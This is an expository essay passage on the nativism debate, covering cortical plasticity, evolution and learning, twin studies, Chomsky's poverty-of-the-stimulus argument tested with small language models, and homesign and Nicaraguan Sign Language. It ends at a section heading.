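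Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's definition as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. But they doubt that stronger signals alone can explain why activity in visual cortex depends on the grammar of a sentence or the difficulty of a sum. They also point out that responses to speech and mathematics are stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, which suggests that early development matters.

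Brain scans of babies help to show where these responses come from. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared 475 infants, most of them a few weeks old, with 30 adults born blind and 50 sighted adults. They measured how closely activity in different brain areas rose and fell together at rest. In sighted adults, activity in visual areas matched activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement more closely than it matched activity in the prefrontal cortex. The reverse was true in blind adults.

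Most of the infants' visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, while their primary visual cortex fell between those of the blind and sighted adults. Blindness therefore need not create the link between visual and prefrontal areas, which supports Makin and Krakauer's view that the input is not new. But the sighted pattern is not present at birth either, so experience must help form it. Blind adults also had closer links within each half of the brain than either of the other groups, probably as an effect of blindness.

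If a blind person's visual cortex processes grammar, that would be strong evidence that the tissue is not innately restricted to vision. But it would not prove that a general mechanism learned the grammar, since an inherited system for language might be guiding the learning and using spare tissue. So although empiricists should expect flexible tissue, nativists can accept it too.

### Evolution and learning as nested processes

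Evolution shapes how animals learn, though the dispute can make evolution and learning look like rivals. Zador describes them as two nested processes, an outer loop and an inner loop. In the inner loop, an animal's experience changes its brain over its lifetime. In the outer loop, animals that do well leave more offspring, so over many generations natural selection changes the brains that animals start with and how they learn.

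How much of an animal's ability should be inborn rather than learned depends on the circumstances. Suppose the young of one species are born with 98% of their adult ability, while those of another are born with 50% and need a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive. Learning is an advantage when it makes the adults more capable or when conditions change too quickly for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

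Learning can in turn speed up evolution, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated animals with 20 switches in their brains, where only one of about a million possible combinations was useful. Evolution alone could not reach that combination step by step, because an animal with 19 switches right did no better than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan then let some animals set some of their switches by trial and error. Animals born with more of their other switches correct found the full combination sooner and had more offspring, so correct settings spread through the population even though no animal passed on what it had learned.

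In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) did something similar with neural networks. They trained each network briefly, then chose the parents of the next generation by how well they performed. The offspring inherited their parents' connections as they were before training, with small random changes.

One task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at this before full training than networks with random connections. But they needed only 148 rounds of training to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The evolved networks also learned to distinguish all the levels of grouping at once, whereas ordinary networks first separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish.

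If the result holds up, a newborn's lack of skill is poor evidence for a blank slate, because natural selection can prepare an animal to learn something without giving it any visible skill at birth. The journal, *eLife*, rated the evidence "incomplete", and the reviewers had several doubts. One objected that the offspring inherited every connection, which the genomic bottleneck rules out for real brains, and wanted a comparison with networks that had repeated short training but no selection, to show that selection produced the result. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned, so the experiment could not show whether evolution favours general learners or specialised ones.

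The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, proposes to test this by letting evolution shape both a neural network's starting connections and its learning rule. Researchers usually start a network with random connections and a learning rule that people designed, which builds in something close to empiricism.

Grimmer's example is a species of bird whose young must learn to recognise predators, with different predators in each generation. Every mistake carries a small chance of death, ε. If the bird's chance of making a mistake at encounter *n* is fₙ, its chance of surviving childhood is the product of (1 − εfₙ) over all the encounters. If ε is 1%, a bird that makes 20 mistakes before it has learned the predators has about an 82% chance of surviving, and one that makes 60 has about 55%, even if both end up equally skilled.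 Selection therefore favours learning quickly as well as eventually learning well.

Grimmer shows mathematically that the pressure on the genes has two parts. One improves the starting connections, perhaps by giving the birds an innate ability to detect edges or to tell a threat in the sky from one in the water. The other improves the learning rule, making it either better for many subjects or specialised for a few. Which changes are favoured depends on the environment, so a simulation could support either side. Grimmer provides the mathematics for such a test but no simulation results. Researchers would still have to choose a realistic environment and limit on what genes can specify, and these choices could decide the outcome.

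### Innate drives and learned values

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a compromise that places innateness and learning in different parts of the brain. In the 2022 essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that it produces nothing useful until it has learned something. Its layout and learning rules are still innate. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate circuits for drives and reflexes such as hunger, pain and fear. These circuits also steer the learning by supplying rewards and directing attention.

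*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* attributes a similar view to the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who called the neocortex "fundamentally tabula rasa at birth" and traced basic emotions to older parts of the brain. On this view, an innate circuit makes a baby look at faces, and the cortex learns to tell them apart. The view fits the ferret experiments well, but it would be hard to defend if researchers found a part of the cortex that did something useful for an animal before any learning, including learning from activity in the womb.

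The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection to blank-slate views in a 2022 essay, *The heritability of human values*. He was criticizing shard theory, a proposal by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that people acquire their values through learning, guided by fairly simple innate rewards. Miller replied that studies of twins and adopted children have found genetic influences on political, religious and moral attitudes, and that the influence of genes often grows with age.

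Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores on some attitude correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.4, the standard estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.4. Genetic differences would then account for about 40% of the variation in the attitude among the people studied, provided that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments.

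Such results refute the idea that genes have no effect on people's values, but they do not show that the values themselves are innate. Genes might make one child more fearful than another, and the fearful child might learn to value security. Shard theory and Byrnes's account both allow for this, because people can inherit different reward circuits. Heritability measures only differences between people, so a twin study would not detect a learning system that everyone inherited in the same form.

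### Nativism and forecasts for AI

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, once remarked that strong nativism would push back forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as an AI that can do or learn whatever people can. This was reasonable at the time, because if human abilities depend on many specialised systems that evolved over millions of years, engineers might have to work out and build each one. Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense.

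Language models have since become fluent in many languages and learned to program and prove theorems, though their designers did not build in a separate system for each of these skills. Nativism about people is therefore a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI than it once seemed.

This success is less useful as evidence about people, because the models learn from far more language than a child hears. Grimmer cites figures of 100 million words for a person and about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Grimmer compares the larger figure with the 730 billion words that a line of parents and children would have heard over 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. But those ancestors could not pass on what they heard in the way that a language model stores information from its training text. Natural selection could only favour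 the children who learned best, and whatever it gave them had to fit through the genomic bottleneck.

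## How children learn to form questions

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a small verb such as "is", "can" or "will". "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out how to do this just from what they hear, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. This became the most famous argument for nativism.

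### Two rules that fit the same questions

Suppose a child has heard many questions like "Is the man tall?" and "Can the dog swim?" These fit both the rule "move the first auxiliary to the front" and the rule "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front", because the two rules produce the same question when a sentence has only one auxiliary. Small children therefore can't work out which rule is right from most of what they hear.

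In *Innateness and Language*, the philosopher Gabe Dupre gives an example where the rules produce different results: "The man who is tall is in the room." The first "is" belongs to the clause "who is tall", which describes the man, and the second belongs to the main clause. Moving the first "is" to the front gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the second gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall in the room?"

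A child can apply the first-auxiliary rule by going through the words in order, but the main-clause rule requires knowing how the words group together. A child can't find the main clause's auxiliary by counting words, because the subject can be any length ("the man who is taller than the man who is short"). Chomsky concluded that grammatical rules apply to the structure of a sentence rather than the order of its words, a principle called structure dependence.

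The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, as Dupre sets it out, has five premises. Applied to questions, they are:

1. Children come to know that the main clause's auxiliary is the one that moves.
2. They learn from the speech around them, which consists almost entirely of sentences that fit both rules.
3. They have general learning abilities, such as noticing patterns and judging what is probable.
4. These abilities could not get them from that speech to the right rule.
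5. Whatever makes up the difference is specific to language.

The first four premises imply that children bring something innate to the task. The fifth is needed to show that it is knowledge of language. Without the fifth, it could be something broader, such as a tendency to see any sequence as made of parts within parts. Chomsky accepted the fifth premise because the right rule seems to require grammatical ideas like "main clause", while the wrong one requires only the idea of "first".

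Chomsky called the innate, language-specific part universal grammar, and linguists have changed their minds about what it contains. In the 1980s many thought it consisted of fixed principles plus a set of switches, or parameters. One switch determined whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese, and a child could set it after hearing a few sentences. Parameters made learning easy to explain, but it is unclear why natural selection would have given people a switch for word order. Since the 1990s Chomsky and many others have tried to reduce universal grammar to one operation, Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one and can then join the result to something else. The genome could easily encode this small amount of innate content, but linguists still have to show that the reduced theory explains as much as the older ones did.

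Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) argue in *Child language acquisition* that universal grammar does not help explain learning even where it seems most useful. For example, a child born with the idea of an auxiliary would still have to find out which of the sounds they hear are auxiliaries.

### What children say and what they hear

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether children ever use the wrong rule. They had children aged three to nearly six ask a doll questions, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." Children younger than about four and a half got 38% of the questions right, and older ones got 80%. None of the children said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", the mistake the first-auxiliary rule would produce.

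This is good evidence that children of that age do not simply move the first auxiliary. But many of their mistakes had an extra "is", as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", and nobody can tell which "is" the child had copied. Even the youngest had been listening to English for three years, so the experiment could not rule out that they had learned the rule. Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine later found that even at six and seven, children got only about 65% of such questions right.

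Chomsky claimed that a person might live for years without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is correct. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four arguments of this kind and concluded that none of them held up. In recordings of adults talking to a child, they found "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" In the underlying statement, "the other dolly that was in here is where", the first auxiliary is "was", but the speaker has moved "is". A child who noticed this could reject the first-auxiliary rule.

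Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that such sentences exist but are too rare to learn from. They estimated that about one in 2,000 sentences in the speech they searched was of this kind. They argued that a child might never hear one, and that a child sensitive enough to learn from so few examples would also learn from adults' mistakes. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances addressed to children for yes/no questions of the decisive kind and found one.

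Ten million words of simple English contain about 1.4 million sentences. At Legate and Yang's rate, about 700 of those sentences would show a child which rule for forming questions is correct, but at MacWhinney's rate there might be none. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether children can learn about yes/no questions from questions that begin with "where" or "what".

The linguists Howard Lasnik and Jeffrey Lidz think the counts are largely irrelevant. Hearing "Is the man who is tall in the room?" shows a child that the main clause's auxiliary can move, but not that the relative clause's auxiliary can't. A child who believed that either could move would never hear a sentence that proved them wrong, and parents seldom correct grammar. Dupre points out that this is a new argument rather than a defence of the old one, since it accepts that children may hear enough to reject the first-auxiliary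 rule.

The new argument applies to many other constructions. We can turn "Selim will sell his car" into "What will Selim sell?", but we cannot turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell and his bike?" Linguists call a part of a sentence an "island" if a question word cannot move out of it. English speakers agree on which parts are islands, even though no one taught them this.

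### Learning from probabilities

Empiricists answer that children can learn far more from ordinary speech than these counts suggest. Their best-known evidence is about how babies find words, a simpler problem. Speakers do not pause between words, so a baby hears "prettybaby" rather than "pretty baby". One clue is that "tty" often follows "pre", while many different syllables can follow "tty". The probability that one syllable follows another is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the first syllable occurs. This probability tends to be high inside words and low between them.

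In 1996 the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-olds could pick out words using only the probability that one syllable follows another. They played the infants an unbroken stream of four made-up three-syllable words, with no pauses or stress to mark where the words ended. The words shared no syllables, and no word came twice in a row. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but after a word's last syllable, any of the other three words could begin, each with a probability of one in three. Afterwards the infants showed more interest in new arrangements of the syllables than in the words from the stream, which meant they had used these probabilities to tell the two apart.

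This experiment makes it much less likely that babies need innate knowledge of language to find words, although the linguist Charles Yang doubts that the probabilities in real speech are reliable enough for this. The experiment is weaker evidence about how children learn to form questions, because the correct rule depends on how words group together, not on which syllables are next to each other.

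Probability also provides an answer to Lasnik and Lidz. If either auxiliary could move and speakers chose each one half the time, the chance that ten decisive questions would all have the main clause's auxiliary at the front would be 1 in 1,024. If only that auxiliary can move, the chance is 1. A child who uses this Bayesian reasoning can therefore learn from what people never say. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Wonnacott built a computer model that used the same kind of reasoning to learn that English speakers say "passed Alonzo the suitcase" but not "donated the museum the money". The method works only if the learner considers the right rule, so part of the original problem remains.

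Children can also use indirect evidence about the rule from other kinds of sentences. They hear "the man who is tall" in the same places as "he", which suggests that the phrase is a single unit. A child who knows that "He is in the room" becomes "Is he in the room?" and treats the whole phrase like "he" will correctly form "Is the man who is tall in the room?" without having heard a question like it.

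Some of children's mistakes are harder for empiricists to explain. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that Ted ordered neither. In Mandarin, the same sentence normally means that there was at least one of the two that he did not order. Children learning Mandarin at first understand it in the English way, which they cannot have picked up from their parents. Nativists argue that children start with the narrower meaning because later experience can correct it, whereas nothing they hear would correct a meaning that was too broad. But starting with the narrower meaning would be sensible for any learner whom nobody corrects, so the strategy need not be specific to language. Children learning Korean also do not seem to follow this strategy with a similar construction.

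### Training networks on as many words as a child hears

Researchers can use neural networks to test whether indirect evidence is enough. They remove the decisive sentences from a body of text, train a network on the rest, and see whether it still learns the rule. If it does, the rule can be learned without those sentences, though children may not learn it in the same way.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, did this for four constructions. Their test, PoSH-Bench, consists of 4,500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The constructions are:

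- Yes/no questions, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Islands, such as "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which concerns whom a word like "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- "Wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

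The researchers trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. A child hears very roughly 10 to 50 million words by the age of five. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, including speech to children, and the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. The researchers also made versions of these three sets without the decisive sentences for questions and binding. Their filter was deliberately broad, and for questions it removed 0.22% of sentences, more than Legate and Yang had counted.

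The researchers compared transformers, the design behind today's language models; LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words; and a simpler model that predicted each word from the four before it. After training on 10 million words of text that excluded the decisive sentences, only the transformers scored above chance on all four constructions.

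| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words, decisive sentences removed | Transformer, 100 million words, nothing removed | OpenAI's original GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

These results count against the claim that such constructions cannot be learned without innate grammar, but the evidence is weakest for Chomsky's own example. The score of 55.7% is barely better than guessing, and with ten times as much text it was no longer reliably above chance. The transformers also failed on one type of binding sentence, which the overall binding score doesn't show. They got 61% right on sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", but only 45% on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

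Restoring the decisive sentences to their natural rate made no consistent difference. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia did better on questions, at 61%, but scored only 26% on "wanna", which rarely appears in Wikipedia. A shortage of "wanna" in the training text probably also explains GPT-2's low score. GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, scored above 90% on every type of sentence in the test.

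Children seem to need less language than the networks. Their accuracy on binding rises from about 58% at the age of four to 89% at six and a half, while the transformers reached 73% after 100 million words. The comparison is rough, because the children had to act out or produce sentences, while the networks chose between two. For questions, this difference makes the children's results more impressive, since a child who guessed would get far fewer than half right.

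Yang and colleagues then tried giving small transformers a helpful inductive bias before or during training on 10 million words. They trained one group first on strings of nested brackets, which have parts within parts, as sentences do. They steered another group's attention towards words that are closely related grammatically. They made a third group rely mainly on recent words at first, as a child with a small working memory might, and relaxed this limit as training went on.

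The grammar-guided networks did best on broad tests of grammar, followed by those that started with a short memory. On PoSH-Bench the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Guidance from grammar helped with questions and binding, while bracket practice combined with a short memory helped with islands. None of these biases closed the gap with children. The grammar-guided networks relied on a separate program to analyse each sentence, so their success doesn't explain how a child would learn to do this.

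### How much the small models prove

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews this kind of research, including BabyLM, a competition first held in 2023 to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. On BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs, the best models in the review scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual adults.

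Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because the models do much worse on the rare constructions that the argument is about. Researchers also trained the models on the same text up to ten times, so a model trained on "100 million words" may process a billion. Only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech, and the review found no consistent benefit from using speech addressed to children. If the models learned as children do, the kind of language they were trained on should probably matter more.

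The two papers agree more than their emphasis suggests. If a network trained on ordinary speech beats chance on a construction, that speech contains useful evidence about it. Showing that the evidence is enough requires the network to do about as well as a child. Transformers have beaten chance on all four constructions, though only barely on questions, but they have not done about as well as children on any of them.

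The training method also affects which rule a network learns. In 2018 R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen found that networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same sentences with a different, more realistic goal, and these networks learned the structural rule. When a network fails to learn the structural rule, the cause may therefore be how researchers trained it rather than a lack of evidence in the sentences.

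Another approach is to have the network learn its starting bias. McCoy and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths took this approach in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They generated many small artificial languages from a Bayesian model that treated some kinds of pattern as more likely than others. They then adjusted a network's starting connections until it could learn any of these languages quickly. The network could learn new artificial patterns from few examples, as a Bayesian model can, and also parts of English grammar from real sentences.

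This resembles the work by Midler and Vazquez, in which simulated evolution prepared networks to learn faster. It shows that a learner can have a strong bias towards language-like patterns without containing explicit rules of grammar. It also gives nativists some support, because the network's fast learning came from preparation on artificial languages chosen to resemble human ones in certain ways.

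### Impossible languages

Chomsky and his supporters have another objection to using language models as evidence about people. They think innate biases rule out many conceivable languages, which they call impossible languages. For example, no known language forms questions by reversing the word order. *The false promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 newspaper article by Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, so their success is no evidence of how people learn.

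An adult may still be able to learn an "impossible" language. In a 2003 experiment, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real Italian and a version with unnatural rules, and the adults learned both about equally well. But a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the unnatural rules. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites this and similar experiments as evidence that the brain treats the two kinds of language differently.

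Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about models in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained copies of GPT-2 on ordinary English and on English they had altered, for instance by shuffling or reversing the words. The networks learned ordinary English more easily, which suggested that they shared some human biases.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine languages and six kinds of alteration. The networks found the real language easier to learn than the altered version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two. Russian and Italian were harder for the networks than any altered version of the other seven languages.

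Ziv and colleagues trained their networks somewhat differently from Kallini's team and accept that this might have affected the results. But they argue that a real preference for human languages should persist despite such small changes. Reversing sentences is also a questionable test of whether a network is sensitive to structure, because words that belong together stay together.

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse language models of different sizes predicted altered English than ordinary English. When the researchers moved a grammatical marker four words away from its verb, GPT-2 did 33% worse, while a model with 14 billion adjustable connections did only 1% worse. When they shuffled words at random, the larger model still did 39% worse, because there was no rule to learn.

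This supports Chomsky's claim that powerful models can learn unnatural rules, but it is not a fair test of whether they learn them as easily as natural ones. The larger models had already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, so learning altered English may have been more like cracking a code than learning a first language.

Critics also disagree about what it would mean if networks found impossible languages harder. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the altered languages networks struggle with are more complex or more random, so any learner would find them hard and the difficulty would not be a sign of a human-like bias. They also say that networks learned several of Kallini's altered languages almost as easily as English. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on Kallini's study, reply that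 all of them were harder than English. Both claims could be true if some of the differences were small.

*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) suggests a reason for the pattern. The alterations that cause networks the most trouble change which words occur near each other, so networks may be biased towards patterns among neighbouring words. Such a bias would help with language, since related words tend to be close together, but it could also help with many other sequences.

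The models are therefore difficult to use against nativism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* explains. If networks learn every language equally easily, they seem too unlike people to provide much evidence about them. But if they learn human languages more easily because their design favours grammar, they are no longer evidence that learning can do without innate grammar. Empiricists need networks that learn human languages more easily for general reasons. The bias towards nearby words is a promising but incomplete example.

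### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts, and that nothing predicts what people will say or write as well as a language model. He concludes that language models are the best theory of language we have. Since they have no innate grammar and no separate systems for grammar and meaning, he says, linguists should stop assuming that people do.

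Critics including Roni Katzir, Veno Volenec and Charles Reiss have rejected this argument. One major objection rests on Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they actually say. Performance also depends on memory, attention and what people want to talk about. Text reflects a mixture of all these, so a model might predict it well without having learned the rules that people know. Piantadosi also has to explain why languages have islands at all, and good predictions alone do not explain this.

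In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) take a middle position. They think language models show that grammar can be learned in ways few linguists expected, but do not replace linguistic theory. In their 2026 reply to critics, they say the models do not disprove innate biases. The models do suggest that the biases a learner needs can be mild preferences, many of them useful outside language, rather than strict rules about grammar.

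Of these positions, Futrell and Mahowald's fits the evidence best. Large models use complicated grammar fluently even though nobody gave them a universal grammar, which is enough to reject the strong claim that no learner could acquire such grammar without one. But their success doesn't fully support general learning, because engineers designed transformers partly to connect words that are far apart, and this design may favour language in ways that are hard to detect.

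How children learn grammar is a separate, unanswered question. Large language models learn from far more language than a child does. When researchers reduce the training text to what a child might hear, the models fall well short of a six-year-old on several of the most important constructions. Innate grammar could explain why children learn more efficiently, but so could a better general learning method, or being able to see what people are talking about and talk back.

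The case for universal grammar would be much weaker if a neural network with no bias specific to language heard about 30 million words once, learned to form questions as well as a six-year-old, and made the same kinds of mistakes as children along the way. Beating chance by a few percentage points would not settle the matter. Even the more successful network would have had fluent speech to learn from, which some deaf children who invent their own signs lack.

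## Deaf children who create a language of their own

A child learning to form questions has already heard years of fluent speech. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some grow up with neither speech they can hear nor a sign language they can see. To communicate with their families, they develop their own gesture systems, which researchers call homesign. If homesign has grammar, the children can't simply have picked it up from a language they were learning.

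### Gestures without a language to copy

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues at the University of Chicago began studying such children in the 1970s. The children's schools taught only spoken language and discouraged parents from signing, but many of the children learned little speech (Goico and Horton, 2023, *Homesign*). Goldin-Meadow's team filmed the children with toys and picture books and analysed their gestures.

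Each child used the same gesture for the same thing on different occasions. The children built gestures from a small set of handshapes and movements, and they put the gestures for an action and for whoever did it in a consistent order. They also combined two statements in one string of gestures, for example that a soldier marches and that he beats a drum. Some strings had parts within parts, as spoken sentences do. A child might point at a bird, make a gesture meaning "bird", and use the pair as a single unit, "that bird", in a longer string meaning "that bird pedals".

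Goldin-Meadow's team found similar ordering among homesigners in the United States, China and Turkey. The University of Chicago Magazine reported that the systems of American and Taiwanese children did not follow the structure of English or Mandarin.

People who can hear gesture as they talk, so the children might have copied their parents. *Structural biases that children bring to language learning* (Flaherty, Hunsicker and Goldin-Meadow, 2021) compared seven homesigners in Nicaragua and four in the United States with their hearing relatives. Nicaraguans often gesture without speaking, so the children there had more to copy. In both countries, however, the children's gestures were more complex than their relatives', and children with more complex gestures did not tend to have relatives with more complex gestures. The lack of correlation is weak evidence because there were only eleven children.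 Stronger evidence against copying is that the relatives almost never produced combinations like "that bird". But the researchers counted only gestures directed at the child, so they may have missed some that the child saw relatives make to each other.

Carrigan and Coppola (2017) found that mothers understood their grown-up deaf child's gestured descriptions of events less well than a hearing sibling's descriptions of the same events in Spanish. This would be odd if the deaf children had learned the gesture system from their mothers.

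Children do borrow some gestures, and in one study researchers traced about 73% of American homesigners' emblems (gestures with a fixed meaning, such as "give me") to their mothers. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow, 2025) compared how clearly four children and their mothers formed their handshapes. The mothers' handshapes were clear in emblems but looser when they pointed, while the children's were equally clear in both. Kita and colleagues conclude that the children had introduced a basic property of language, a set of distinct forms that stay the same whatever they mean. But the emblems gave the children clear handshapes to copy, and a general learner might have extended these to pointing.

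Hearing adults can also produce some structure of this kind on the spot. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes an experiment in which adults who knew no sign language described moving objects. They typically used one gesture for the object and its path together when they could talk, but separate gestures for the object and then its path when they had to stay silent. Some of homesign's structure may therefore come from having to communicate entirely by hand, although these adults already knew a language and may have drawn on it.

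Goldin-Meadow calls the features that children develop without a language to copy "resilient", and argues in *Mind Hidden in Our Hands* (2024) that each child can reinvent them. Goico and Horton object that the early research portrayed homesigners as isolated and left out much of their social lives. Their criticism does not explain where "that bird" came from, but it is a good reason not to describe homesign as something a child creates alone.

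### The schools in Managua

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another before the 1970s. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) reports that a school opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 deaf students and had 100 by 1979. A vocational school for adolescents followed in 1980, and by 1983 the schools had more than 400 deaf students. (*The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* dates the first school to 1974 and gives lower numbers.) The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But the students could gesture to each other on the buses and in the school grounds, and their homesigns began to merge into a shared system. New children arrived every year and learned the system from those already there, and it became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

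Senghas and Coppola measured how one part of its grammar changed. A signer can make a sign in front of the chest or move it to one side. In many sign languages, making "see" and "pay" towards the same side shows that the man someone saw is also the man someone paid. Senghas and Coppola showed 24 signers a two-minute cartoon and filmed each one telling the story to another deaf person. They counted how often signers used location this way, which the researchers called shared reference, and how often signers used it for anything else.

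| | Joined by 1983 | Joined after 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Average years of signing | 14 | 8 |
| Shared-reference uses of location, per verb | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Other uses of location, per verb | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Units of meaning signed per minute | 194 | 234 |

The second group used location for shared reference about 40% more often than the first, but no more often for other purposes. They also signed faster despite having fewer years of practice, so incomplete mastery of the older signers' language is unlikely to explain the difference. In later tests, only the second group took a sign's location as a clue to who was involved.

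The change came from children. Among people who had joined by the age of ten, the second group used shared reference more than the first, but among those who had joined later, the groups did not detectably differ. These results are tentative because each comparison involved only eight people. *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* also points out that the groups differed in their age on arrival and in whether there were signers to learn from. Senghas and Coppola reduced this problem by comparing people who had started at similar ages.

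### Learning a first language late

The age effect in Managua fits other evidence for a critical period, a stage early in life when a person must encounter a first language to learn it fully. The best-known early evidence came from children such as Genie, who grew up in extreme isolation, so nobody could separate the effects of lacking language from those of trauma. Better evidence comes from deaf people who grew up in ordinary families but first encountered a sign language late.

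*American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes tests of 30 adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. All understood its basic word order almost perfectly. But those who had started after age 12 often left out required parts of signs, or used a sign as a fixed whole where it should have changed with its meaning. Even people who had started between four and six did worse on these parts of grammar than people who had signed from birth.

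Late learners can also have trouble with word order when they produce sentences. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age* analysed 478 signed descriptions of pictures. When late learners mentioned both who acted and what the action affected, they did not settle on one order. Their patterns resembled those of newly emerging sign languages, although the people around them used a mature sign language.

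The harm seems to come from having no first language early in life, rather than from learning a sign language late. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, asked deaf users of British Sign Language to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The later people had started learning the language, up to about age eight, the less accurate they were. Those who started after that showed no further decline, apparently because they already knew English and could build on it.

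Nativists find the critical period for language suggestive because adults are better than children at learning most other complicated subjects, so whatever fades with age may be specific to language. But a critical period shows only that the brain must receive language early, not that it already contains any grammar. General-purpose brain tissue might become less flexible with age too. Dupre lists critical periods among the suggestive but inconclusive evidence for nativism.

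### The nativist reading

Nativists see these children as an extreme case of the poverty of the stimulus. The usual argument concerns children who must choose between two rules that both fit what they hear, whereas these children had only a partial grammar to observe, or none. The homesigners still produced units that their relatives almost never used, and the youngest children in Managua made the language they found there more systematic.

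Children may supply grammar themselves, but none has invented a complete language alone. Senghas and Coppola suggest that one childhood may be too short. A child might do part of the work before the critical period ends, and the next group of children could continue from there. Senghas and Coppola leave open whether the abilities involved are specific to language or more general, so their results do not by themselves support nativism in the strict sense.

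### Passing a language down a chain

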